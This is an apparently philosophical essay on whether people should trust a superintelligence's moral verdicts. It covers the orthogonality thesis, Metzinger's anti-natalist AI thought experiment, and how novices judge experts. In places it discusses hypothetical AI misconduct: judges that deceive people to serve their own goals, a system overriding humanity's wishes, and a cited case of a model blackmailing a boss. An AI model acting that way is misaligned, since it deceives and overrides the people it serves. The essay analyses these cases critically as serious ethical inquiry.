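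More familiar evidence for moral realism is that people seem to improve their values. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) mentions Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Charles Dickens's story who comes to prefer warmth and company to money. Most readers think Scrooge's fundamental values have changed and that he is better for it. Müller and Cannon similarly say that humans reflect on their goals and "achieve ethical insight", which suggests that there are moral facts to have insight into.

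Müller and Cannon think the alternative is a relativism in which any goal is as good as any other. Someone who warned that AI might wipe out humanity would then have to add that this is bad only according to her own ethics, and that nobody could discuss whose ethics was better. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this a straw man. He is sceptical of moral realism but discusses ethical positions almost every day. He cites Simon Blackburn, an expressivist who is as certain as any realist that people mustn't stomp on babies, and who thinks that insisting "it is true" often adds little more than emphasis.

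Blackburn can therefore condemn a superintelligence that approves of stomping on babies. But the superintelligence could condemn him with equal confidence, and if neither is responding to a moral fact, it is hard to see why the more intelligent one's attitude should count for more. People can still argue about ethics without moral realism, but they lose the simplest reason to treat a more intelligent mind as an authority on ethics.

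Even if there is a moral truth, it may not favour humans. Mulgan warns that superintelligences designed to be friendly might one day realise that people don't matter and reluctantly set them aside. He thinks trying to make them friendly could increase this danger, because a reliably friendly superintelligence would have to understand first-hand what it is like to have goals that can fail and experiences that can hurt. It would therefore have to be a rational agent, and if Kantians are right, rational agents are the ones whose values converge. A narrower machine, built to exploit stock markets, might never discover the values that count against humans.

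Häggström recalls an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a superintelligence that acted on this truth would turn people, and all other matter within reach, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion galaxies are used to maximise pleasure. Müller and Cannon also allow that a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction is ethically best, though they don't advocate this. A realist therefore can't dismiss a verdict just because it is horrifying, although she can treat her horror as some evidence that the judge is mistaken.

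### Does intelligence help to find it?

Great scientists have differed widely in their morals. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, describes Darwin as very humanitarian, Newton as vindictive and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as amoral. He also names a few who did evil, such as Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who mailed bombs. These examples show that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good morals, but Armstrong hand-picked them, so they can't show whether intelligent people are better or worse on average.

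Armstrong mainly argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, with exceptions much like Bostrom's. He starts with AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that can pursue any goal expressed as a reward. Nobody could build AIXI, but Armstrong imagines asking it to design an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal as effectively as possible. If AIXI succeeded, the agent it designed would be highly intelligent and have that goal.

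Anyone who thinks that some goal, such as making paperclips, is incompatible with high intelligence must say that AIXI would fail if given that goal. Armstrong adds that they must also say that a human society couldn't build an intelligent agent with that goal, even with a million years and huge resources, and that no training or evolution could produce one. They must also say that a society highly motivated to make paperclips couldn't do so effectively, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. This last example is less decisive than it looks, because the society might make paperclips only because someone had threatened it. That would show that intelligence can serve the goal, but not that an intelligent mind could want paperclips for their own sake.

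Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong claims that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally likely. Armstrong says his arguments make the orthogonality thesis more likely to hold for agents people could build, but don't prove it. Real designers will use particular methods and aim at a narrow range of goals. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people switch between the modest claim that these combinations are possible and a stronger one, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI.

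A brilliant mind with terrible values could be possible even if intelligence usually improved values, just as some lifelong smokers live to 100 even though smokers tend to die younger. This difference between what is possible and what is likely matters to someone deciding whether to trust a judge. Whether intelligence does improve values may depend on whether it leads agents to question their goals.

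Müller and Cannon think that a generally intelligent agent would question its goals. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding which goals matter and may give up a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. They then imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. They find it arbitrary to assume, as people who fear AI do, that this program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but could never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

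Häggström replies that the program could consider and reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when everything else is equal. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim about promises is also false, and the program would reject it because of its intelligence.

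He thinks the same problem arises when an agent considers changing its final goal. Like Hibbard considering methamphetamine, it judges the change by what it values now, so a paperclip maximiser would usually refuse to switch to preserving ecosystems. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with any paperclips the captor finds, unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor also promises to build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser agrees, which it does only for the sake of the paperclips.

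Human flexibility about goals may therefore be a sign of confusion rather than superior insight. Häggström suggests that people don't see their final goals clearly, if they have any, so they try out different aims until one feels right and are easily influenced by others. Bostrom also suggests that people may let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Häggström considers a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin one of the closest human approximations to a paperclip maximiser's single-mindedness.

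This reply leaves little room for moral learning. On this account, Scrooge either found out what he had always wanted or drifted into wanting something else, but he didn't discover that kindness is better than greed. A sceptic about moral realism can accept that, but anyone who thinks people sometimes learn to want better things has a reason to doubt the explanation. The addict is also a doubtful example of single-mindedness, since many addicts sincerely want to quit.

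Häggström admits that another part of his case is somewhat circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if the machine changed its goal for that reason, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This answer assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal such as maximising paperclips, which is part of the theory he is defending.

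Müller and Cannon's position also has drawbacks. If general intelligence includes skill at judging goals, a system's success at mathematics or strategy can't show that it is generally intelligent. Someone would have to test its judgment of goals separately, which requires knowing some of the right answers. Their examples also involve agents with several goals. The adult lets the child win because she already cares more about the child's enjoyment than about chess. An agent that cared only about winning would have no other goal to weigh against winning.

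Petersen tries to explain how an agent could reason about a final goal without relying on a deeper one. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program. Programmers would have to decide whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips nobody can use because all the paper and people have become paperclips. They couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was. This leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma: if the AI learns by a standard it wants to meet, that standard seems to be its real final goal, and if it has no standard, any change to its goal is arbitrary.

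His solution is that the AI can try to make all its beliefs and goals fit together, a standard that he considers too formal to be a goal itself. Coherence rules out a goal that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips, or one that requires a material that doesn't exist, as Tegmark's heaven-seeking AI requires souls. Petersen sees this kind of reasoning in a proposal for AI systems that are unsure which utility function is right. Such a system chooses the action *a* that maximises

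Σ *P*(*s*|*a*) Σ *P*(*u*|*s*) *u*(*s*),

where *s* is a possible state of the world and *P*(*u*|*s*) is the probability that *u* is the right utility function in that state. Suppose it is 70 per cent sure that only usable paperclips count, and otherwise thinks that all of them do. A million unusable paperclips are then worth 300,000 to it, so it would rather make 400,000 usable ones. But it would prefer two million unusable ones to either. Much depends on the probabilities, and Petersen says it is a mystery how programmers could specify the rule that supplies them.

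An agent can also be coherent and horrible. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He therefore adds an argument about identity, which begins with Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Like Parfit's man, Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will want to cancel that day, so she might hire thugs to drag her there. Hortense seems less like one person with a strange preference than like two people in conflict.

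To avoid such conflicts, an AI must plan for its later versions to share its goals. Since software can be copied and split, it will see no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant that continues its work. Petersen applies the same reasoning to the past. The AI's designers gave it a goal, just as it gives one to its successors, so learning what its own goal is includes learning what they wanted. They presumably wanted paperclips that could hold paper. Their goals are connected with other people's, so the AI will end up trying to make everyone's goals cohere, which Petersen thinks plausibly is ethical reasoning.

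Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from an agent's successors to its predecessors. An agent wants its successors to share its goals because this helps to achieve them, but it has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. A musician whose parents wanted him to inherit the farm can understand why they had him and still coherently choose to play the violin. Petersen himself gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical", because his argument needs many plausible claims to be true together. He also exempts goals simple enough to program exactly, such as maximising the number of objects with a specified alloy, shape and size. If he is right about the rest, though, the judge will at least have taken the judged agent's goals into account in forming its own.

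Jessica Taylor's *Book review: Xenosystems* describes a very different view of reflection, held by the British philosopher Nick Land. He believes in a "Will-to-Think", a drive to reflect and improve oneself that extends to one's own values. Land claims that a mind able to question its goals would not keep one set by something less intelligent than itself. In his view, keeping it would be intentional stupidity, and a mind that restricted itself in this way would probably lose a fight with one that didn't. *Of Machines and Monkeys* reports that he also appeals to basic drives that would motivate any intelligence. He regards these drives, above all the drive for more intelligence, as the only final goals that matter.

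Taylor thinks the argument defeats the less technical versions of orthogonality, which assume that intelligence should serve values humans already have. But a paperclip maximiser can also seek intelligence in order to make more paperclips, so keeping its final goal need not make it stupid. It might still lose to a rival that devoted no resources to paperclips, but losing wouldn't show that its values were worse, only that it was weaker. If Land's kind of superintelligence condemned friendship for doing too little to increase intelligence, a person could reasonably ask why more intelligence was worth having.

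Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, because they absorb values and knowledge together from human writing. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably say that it is wrong. If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it won't suggest using human flesh as raw material.

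Heylighen also argues that a mind whose intelligence was separate from its values couldn't cope with the real world, because it would have too many possibilities to examine. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, allows 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Living things avoid this problem because their values direct their attention. An animal spits out a bitter berry without working out whether it is poisonous. Language models learn what is relevant from text written by people who had such values.

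Chess is an awkward example for this argument, because programs such as AlphaZero, which Müller and Cannon mention, play it better than any human while aiming only to win. These programs don't examine every sequence of moves, because they can estimate which positions are promising. They use those estimates to choose what to examine, and kindness plays no part in this. Heylighen could reply that the real world is far more open-ended than chess, so a single goal may be a much poorer guide there. That would still show only that a capable agent needs many standards of relevance, which an agent with bad values, such as a burglar, can also have.

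His point about language models is stronger, but it concerns what one kind of AI tends to do. It is therefore evidence about which goals are likely, and doesn't refute Bostrom's claim about which are possible. The values that models absorb also don't always prevail. Heylighen describes how a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the boss, and he recommends training models to avoid such methods. He also cites research suggesting that models improve at moral reasoning as they improve at reasoning in general. This supports a link between intelligence and moral skill, but the researchers seem to measure that skill by human standards, such as a psychologist's stages of moral development.

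A judge that learned its values from human writing could therefore be very useful to someone whose goal conflicted with principles that she and nearly everyone else accept. But its agreement with those principles wouldn't be independent evidence for them, because it learned them from people who hold them. If the writers all shared a moral mistake, the judge would probably have learned that too.

### Would the judge report what it finds?

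An agent can know a moral truth without caring about it. Häggström imagines the Go program learning that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The program might agree and still kill them, because its only goal is to win at Go. Morality would stop it only if an objectively true morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and any such agent that learned it would act on it. Häggström calls these conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute each of them.

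A judge's verdict can be good evidence even if the judge doesn't act on what it knows, as long as it tells people the truth. A tax cheat can teach an accurate course on tax law. Likewise, a superintelligence that cared only about Go might answer moral questions honestly if lying gained it nothing. But if it could win more games by convincing people that their goals were worthless, it would have a reason to tell them so regardless of what it had concluded. Orthogonality therefore matters even to a moral realist who is sure that intelligence leads to moral knowledge.

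Bostrom describes several ways an intelligent agent could fail to act on moral beliefs, even if such beliefs can motivate agents by themselves. A stronger desire might override them. The agent might never acquire them, however intelligent it became. Or its mind might be so alien that it contained nothing much like a human belief or desire. An agent with an overriding desire could know the moral truth and have a motive to hide it, and an agent that never acquired moral beliefs would have no moral beliefs to report.

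Müller and Cannon reply that anyone who relies on moral insight without moral motivation must show that such insight is possible. They also ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. It might not be, but the Go program is highly motivated and lacks only moral motivation. Their reply also depends on a close connection between knowing what is right and wanting to do it, and that connection seems weak because some people knowingly do wrong.

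Even a judge that always acted on the moral truth might lie. If the moral truth were that we should maximise pleasure, the judge would have to deceive people whenever this produced more pleasure overall. People could believe everything the judge said if morality forbade all deception, but they would have to know this about morality before relying on the judge's word.

### If realism is true, false or uncertain

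Suppose that moral realism is true and a superintelligence condemns a woman's goal. How much she should change her mind depends on how likely the superintelligence is to find the truth and report it. Say she initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her goal is bad. She also thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the superintelligence knows the truth and is reporting it, and that otherwise it has a 50 per cent chance of condemning any goal, good or bad. It would then condemn a bad goal with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and a good one with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. After hearing the verdict, she should raise her estimate of the chance that her goal is bad from 10 to about 21 per cent.

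With these invented figures, she has good reason to reconsider her goal but would probably still be right to keep it. A more intelligent judge should shift her view further only if the extra intelligence makes it better at finding moral truths and no less honest about them. The same condition applies to Bostrom's later proposal that people defer to a superintelligence because its beliefs are more likely to be true than theirs.

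If realism is false, an external verdict on her goal expresses the judge's values. She might adopt those values if she finds them attractive once she understands them, but their authority would then come from her own response. The judge could still criticise her goal internally, and it might predict what she would conclude after learning and thinking more. That conclusion could be a fact about what is right in the weaker sense of realism that Arbital describes. A judge that understood human minds deeply could be a good guide to it, but would still have difficulty separating people's values from their mistakes.

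Someone who is unsure about moral realism should give the verdict some weight, but less than if she were certain that moral facts exist. Häggström reasons the same way about the danger from AI. He doubts the Moral Realism Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the danger. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a superintelligence that revised its goals might settle on almost any goal, whereas the Tall Order would lead every superintelligence to the same one. Häggström also reports Armstrong's suggestion that the truth may lie in between, with a moderate number of goals on which such minds could settle, depending on where they started. A verdict from one of them would then partly reflect the goal its designers first gave it.

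The uncertain woman also has to consider what she would lose by following a mistaken verdict. Even a modest chance that the superintelligence is right to condemn her taste for veal may be reason enough to eat something else, but she would need far more certainty to follow a verdict that she should stop wanting to live.

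## Could a benevolent superintelligence be right that human goals harm humans?

*Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (Metzinger, 2017) describes a superintelligence that reaches a similar verdict about humanity as a whole. The system starts from values that people gave it and, out of kindness, adopts anti-natalism, the view that coming into existence, at least as a human being, is bad, so people should stop having children. The essay was published on the website Edge, which lists Jennifer Jacquet and Nicholas Humphrey as respondents.

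### The system's reasoning

Metzinger asks readers to assume that the system is far better than people at every kind of thinking, including moral reasoning, and that people accept this. It is benevolent and fully respects its makers' values, so it hasn't escaped their control or misread an instruction. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People value happiness very highly, and the system respects this value.
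2. The system studies behaviour and minds on an enormous scale. It finds that conscious creatures suffer more than they could ever discover for themselves, and that their lives almost never reach even a neutral balance of good and bad experience.
3. Suffering isn't simply the reverse of happiness. It brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control. People dimly recognise this when they feel that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a contented person happier.
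4. People therefore have an implicit value that ranks even higher than happiness, which is to minimise suffering.
5. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. It is therefore in the interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth never to exist.
7. People can't see this because of existence bias, an evolved drive to do almost anything to prolong their own existence, even against their own interests.

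The system then "decides to act benevolently", but Metzinger doesn't say what it does.

He presents this as a thought experiment, not a prediction, and claims only that it involves no contradiction, without giving it a probability. He also points out that anti-natalists generally don't want to kill anyone. They want humanity to end peacefully because people have stopped having children. Sobel's perfected self, by contrast, might want a living person dead.

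Metzinger also denies that the scenario requires moral realism. In his view, a sentence such as "One should always minimize the overall amount of suffering" is neither true nor false, and the system has no access to hidden moral facts. It takes the moral intuitions people already have and looks for the best way to make them consistent. Its verdict is therefore meant to rest on people's own intuitions, so that a woman who wants children couldn't dismiss it as an alien preference.

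### What the system could measure

How much people suffer is a question of fact, and a more intelligent judge with more data could answer it much better than people can. For example, it could ask people how they feel at random moments during a week and compare their answers with how they describe the week afterwards. The two can differ, since someone who remembers a holiday as lovely may have been uncomfortable or arguing for much of it.

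But people could suffer more than they notice and still have good lives. If the woman thought she suffered for one hour a day and actually suffered for two, she was badly mistaken, but the other 22 hours might still make up for the suffering. She might have overlooked pleasures too. Metzinger accepts that his premise about unnoticed suffering might be false.

To show that most lives have a negative balance, the system would also have to compare suffering with happiness. Metzinger has proposed a smallest unit of suffering, a moment in which a conscious system has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it. Counting these moments wouldn't show how many minutes with a friend make up for a minute of toothache. He leaves open what measure the system would use, and whether avoiding suffering would have absolute or only relative priority.

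Suppose the system finds a common scale and measures 100 units of happiness and 40 units of suffering in the woman's life (the figures are invented). If a unit of suffering counts *k* times as much as a unit of happiness, the total is 100 − 40*k*, which is 60 if *k* is 1, 20 if *k* is 2, and −20 if *k* is 3. If avoiding suffering has absolute priority, no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering. Better instruments might correct the 100 and the 40, but they wouldn't determine *k*. The system could try to infer *k* from the trade-offs she makes, such as training through a cold winter for one good race in spring. But if her choices suggested that *k* was 1, the system might argue that existence bias had distorted them.

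The intuition about urgency doesn't supply *k* either. A fire brigade puts out a burning house before it helps anyone plant trees, but nobody concludes that the best town would have no houses. Similarly, people can believe that those in pain should get help first and still be glad that people exist. The system has to decide whether the intuition is about whom to help first or about whether anyone should exist, and people may never have settled that themselves.

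The total also leaves out anything that matters to people apart from how their experiences feel. Gloor, in the most detailed reply to Metzinger, *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, considers this a serious omission because people also have life goals and find meaning in them. In Parfit's example, Kate wants most of all to write good books, but she would do badly if judged by how many days she is depressed. In *The Questions*, whose author favours voluntary human extinction, the answer also depends on the theory of value. If preventing and relieving suffering is the only thing valuable in itself, all sentient life should end, but under a theory that treats humans differently from other animals, this conclusion may apply only to people.

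### Would a peaceful end be a loss?

Nobody can suffer from or enjoy not existing. Someone who accepted all the system's measurements would still have to decide whether the happiness that would never exist counts against ending humanity. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as we distinguish dying from being dead.

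Torres considers a superintelligence that uses an argument by the philosopher David Benatar to convince everyone that having children is wrong. Benatar holds that in an empty world, the absence of pain is good, while the absence of pleasure isn't bad. In the scenario, people stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres notes that the case has something in common with Metzinger's.

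On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only if it causes suffering or cuts lives short, so nothing bad has happened if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced. Further-loss views also count what would be missing afterwards, such as happiness, art and unfinished science. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", and some writers estimate that at least 10⁵⁸ people could live in the future. On pro-extinctionist views, an empty world would be better than the present one, though most people who hold these views reject using force to bring it about. Supporters of all three could agree about how much people suffer now and still disagree about whether the superintelligence had done something terrible.

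Torres leans towards an equivalence view but has some sympathy with the others, and thinks suffering counts for more than happiness. The paper lists many of the world's miseries, including 280 million people with depression and 735 million malnourished people. One of its reviewers replied that we should still talk about progress if the number of well-off people is growing. Torres is sceptical but admits this scepticism may be wrong. The list can't settle the matter because it counts only harms, just as a list of only weddings and recoveries from illness couldn't.

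Whether the system uses persuasion or force matters a great deal in Metzinger's scenario, because he expects most people to reject its verdict and declare war on it. Metzinger's German version, *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (2017), adds that the system would know of this risk in advance. If it then prevented births by force or deception, it would frustrate the wishes of living people who wanted children, which it would have to count as suffering by its own standard. Torres's equivalence theorists would also object.

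### Is the wish to live a bias?

The system explains people's resistance with a debunking argument, which challenges a belief by showing that whatever caused it would have done so even if the belief were false. A father who is certain that his daughter gave the best performance in the school play would probably have thought so however well she acted, so his opinion is poor evidence. But she may still have been the best. A debunking argument removes a reason for believing something without showing that the belief is false.

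The conviction that life is worth living seems vulnerable to this kind of argument. Creatures that found life not worth the effort would have left fewer descendants, so evolution would have favoured the conviction even if it was wrong. Metzinger defines existence bias more narrowly, as a drive to prolong one's *own* existence. A person can be terrified of dying and also think that nobody should have children. To explain why people reject anti-natalism, the bias must also make them overrate life in general. Metzinger suggests that it does when he discusses the Swiss philosopher Bruno Contestabile's hypothesis that no world has positive total welfare.

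The aversion to suffering evolved too. An animal that didn't mind burns would probably have died young. Evolution may also explain why suffering feels more urgent than happiness. Missing one meal usually does an animal little harm, but ignoring one predator can kill it, so selection would tend to make alarm more pressing than contentment even if neither mattered more. Metzinger himself says that our desires evolved and that evolution is blind to our interests. If an evolved origin is enough to discredit the wish to live, it also discredits the special importance of suffering, and the system loses the value its verdict depends on.

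Metzinger could reply that pain doesn't depend on a belief. A man with a toothache knows that it hurts, whatever role evolution played. His opinion that his life is worth living is far more open to bias, because it covers decades and relies on memory and comparison. This is a good reason to keep thinking that pain is bad.

However, people feel joy just as directly, so this is an equally good reason to think that joy is good. Philosophy Now's *A Critique of Antinatalism* makes a similar point against people who dismiss joy as brain chemistry but take pain seriously, although both depend on brain chemistry. Metzinger's system doesn't dismiss joy, but it needs suffering to outweigh joy, and the toothache can't show that. Judging how many pleasant evenings would make up for a night of toothache also relies on memory and comparison. If bias can distort the man's opinion of his whole life, it can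 distort this judgment too, in either direction.

A biased estimate also differs from a biased wish. People's estimates of how often they suffer could be biased, because there is a correct figure to compare them with. But if there are no moral facts, as Metzinger believes, there is no correct strength for the wish to live. He says that people may preserve their existence even when this isn't in their best interest, but a person's best interest presumably depends partly on how much she wants to live. If the system sets that wish aside as a distortion before working out her interest, it has assumed part of what it was trying to show.

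Some people's drive to survive may conflict with their other wishes. A dying man might say calmly for months that he wants no more treatment, then panic and demand it whenever his breathing gets worse. If he regrets this each time, "existence bias" seems a fair description, and the evidence for it resembles an addict's sincere wish to quit. But his case isn't evidence that a woman who enjoys her life and feels no such conflict has the same bias, and neither is her rejection of that diagnosis.

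### What the makers meant by "ethics"

Metzinger assumes that the makers have given the system their values, but Gloor thinks this assumption hides the hardest step. He finds merit in the idea of existence bias and sees many reasons to think reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, but he doubts that there is a uniquely correct way to teach an AI ethics. The makers would have to decide precisely what they meant by "ethics" or "altruism", words that people often use vaguely or in different senses. He borrows Tomasik's warning that anyone who expects AI to solve ethics will get "garbage in, garbage out".

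The makers could let the system learn from examples, but somebody would have to choose and label them. The makers would also have to decide how the system should work out what people want. If it relied on revealed preferences, which it would infer from people's choices, it would see people look both ways before crossing the road, take their medicine and have children, and conclude that they want to live and to have children. Because it would assume that people's choices are never mistaken, it could never discover existence bias.

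The system might instead extrapolate what people would want if they were better informed and more principled. It could then discover biases, but Gloor points out that there are many ways to resolve the conflicts within a person's mind. Suppose a man believes that nothing matters more than preventing suffering, but also longs for a daughter. One procedure might treat the longing as a bias and remove it. Another might keep the longing because it survives everything he learns, and conclude that he had overstated his principle. A more intelligent system could carry out either procedure better, but its verdict on his wish would still depend on which procedure its makers had chosen.

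Gloor accepts that a system could reach Metzinger's verdict if its makers' instructions allowed it to, so his reply doesn't show that the scenario is impossible. But the verdict might then reflect the instructions as much as human life. The further suggestion that humans would be wrong to reject such a verdict therefore doesn't follow, though the verdict is still conceivable, as Metzinger claims.

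Gloor suggests that people might accept a shocking verdict if the system could persuade them, by argument and without tricks, that it followed from what they cared about on reflection. In Metzinger's scenario, existence bias prevents most people from accepting the verdict however good the arguments are. They would have to choose between trusting how they had set up the system and trusting their own belief that the outcome was unacceptable. Gloor says that someone who trusted her own belief could argue that the system had not genuinely inquired into human values and had only followed one interpretation of what people should value.

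### Ruling the verdict out in advance

The makers could avoid this situation by forbidding the system to treat the wish to exist as a bias. Gloor takes Metzinger to be asking whether people would want such a ban. Metzinger's best answer to Gloor is that the ban would make one kind of mistake impossible to correct. If slave owners in 1800 had built a wise adviser to help them live by their values, but told it never to question slavery, it might have made them more generous neighbours and more honest merchants without correcting their worst error.

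Gloor agrees that people should stay open to the possibility that they have blind spots, as earlier generations did. But he fears that if there are no moral facts to fix the direction of progress, an unlimited inquiry could lead to something unrelated to what people now mean by ethics. The slave owners' case is persuasive partly because we already know that slavery was wrong. We don't know that the wish to exist is wrong, so the example shows that a veto could do harm, but not that it would in this case.

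The makers could also let the system reach and explain any conclusion but forbid it to act on this one unless people agree. The slave owners' adviser could then have argued against slavery, and some owners might have listened. Metzinger could object that people with existence bias will never agree, so requiring their consent would amount to another veto. But without that requirement, the system could override almost everyone because of a judgment that depended partly on how its makers told it to extrapolate.

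### A happier species

Even if the system is right about how much people suffer, it need not recommend non-existence. Metzinger describes an alternative, Scenario 2, in which the system helps people change their brains so that their lives contain more pleasure than pain, or so that they move beyond both. He notes that wild animals would still suffer, and thinks people would probably go to war over this scenario too. Gloor prefers this outcome because it could win broad support, and he thinks universal anti-natalism most probably could not. Lack of support is a good reason not to impose anti-natalism, but it isn't evidence that the view is false.

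*Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009) is a story about a similar offer. Human explorers meet two alien species, the Baby-Eaters, who eat their own young, and the Super Happy People, who want to end human suffering by altering human minds. The Super Happy People judge pain as creatures who live without it, whereas Metzinger's system claims to apply people's own values. In one of the story's two endings, humans sacrifice a star system with 15 billion inhabitants to avoid the change, which is the kind of resistance Metzinger expects.

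All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* points out that the Super Happy People have friends, create new things and are curious about the universe, so the usual reasons for finding wireheading ugly don't apply to them. This makes the humans' resistance harder to defend. A human could still refuse their offer because she thinks grief is part of loving someone, which is a reason from her own values. But the humans in the story also judge another species' values, since they are horrified by the Baby-Eaters. If they think they may stop the Baby-Eaters for the sake of the young, they need to explain why the Super Happy People may not do the same for human children, who never chose to feel pain.

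## How could a less capable agent check the verdict?

In Metzinger's scenario, people agree that the system reasons better than they do, but most still reject its verdict. Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, from *Superintelligence* (2014), seems to imply that they should accept it. According to the EA Forum's summary of the principle, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs, so humanity should defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

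Deferring to a more intelligent agent is hard to fault on factual questions. If a superintelligence tells an engineer that her bridge will collapse, she would be foolish to open it just because her own calculations gave a different answer. The same reasoning seems to apply to moral facts, if there are any, but philosophers dispute whether greater intelligence improves an agent's beliefs about value. Even if it does, a less capable agent needs some reason to think that a particular judge is reliable and honest about the matter at hand before deferring to it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that some AI systems qualify as "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" because of their demonstrated reliability. An AI system can demonstrate reliability about bridges by predicting which ones will collapse, but it is much less clear how it could demonstrate reliability about what is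 worth wanting.

### How a novice can choose an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone can tell a real doctor from a fake one. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a modern version, in which a novice hears two experts disagree and has to decide whom to believe without time to become an expert himself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that the novice can try either to settle the issue himself or to find out which expert is more reliable. The first approach is unpromising because the experts' training gives them a large advantage over him.

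The philosopher John Hardwig thinks a novice's trust in an expert is therefore always blind. Goldman disagrees, because a novice who doesn't know the expert's reasons can still have his own reasons for thinking they are good or bad. If you are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed and hear a man describe the make and colour of each passing car, you may well believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You can then tell that you should stop trusting him without knowing anything about the cars.

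Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, qualifications and other assessments of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. The novice usually can't check the technical steps of an argument, but he may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, but he warns against relying on a quick and smooth delivery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A superintelligence would probably win a debate against any human critic whichever side it took, so its victory would be very weak evidence that its side was right.

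Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A patient can take a study's funding into account without knowing any oncology. Similarly, if an AI system condemns a woman's goal, she can ask who built the system and what they would gain if she changed her mind. She may find it much harder to discover whether the system itself has aims that her goal obstructs.

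The agreement of other experts is worth less than it seems if they are not independent. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a goal is defective, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two judges' condemning it. Goldman's analysis measures the strength of their combined evidence by

[*P*(*X*|*H*) / *P*(*X*|not *H*)] × [*P*(*Y*|*X*, *H*) / *P*(*Y*|*X*, not *H*)].

The first fraction is the evidence from one judge alone, and the second is what the other judge adds. If the other judge is a follower who always agrees, the second fraction is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. It is also 1 if he agrees 40 per cent of the time whether the first judge is right or wrong. A thousand copies of one AI model would add no more than a thousand followers who always agree. Models from different companies may add more, but they can share errors, as the advanced ones did when they rated exam questions.

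Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of an expert's answers himself, because a question that is too hard for him today can become easy later. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. If an expert keeps giving answers that prove correct, when thousands of wrong answers were possible, the novice can reasonably conclude that she knows something he doesn't. He can then give some credit to the people she has trained or vouches for.

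### Moral judgment has no weather to check

The philosopher Sarah McGrath thinks this kind of evidence is much harder to get in ethics, as she explains in an interview on *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. We can check a weather app by going outside to see if it is raining, and we can test a cobbler's shoes by wearing them, without understanding his theory of shoemaking. But to decide whether to trust Peter Singer, a utilitarian, or Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, we can only compare their answers with what we ourselves think is right, which is not an independent check.

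Pierson and Gibert point out that the people best able to identify a moral expert are those who least need one. Someone with terrible moral judgment will probably choose a moral adviser who shares it. By contrast, someone with a terrible sense of direction can still recognise a good navigator, because the navigator gets her to the station.

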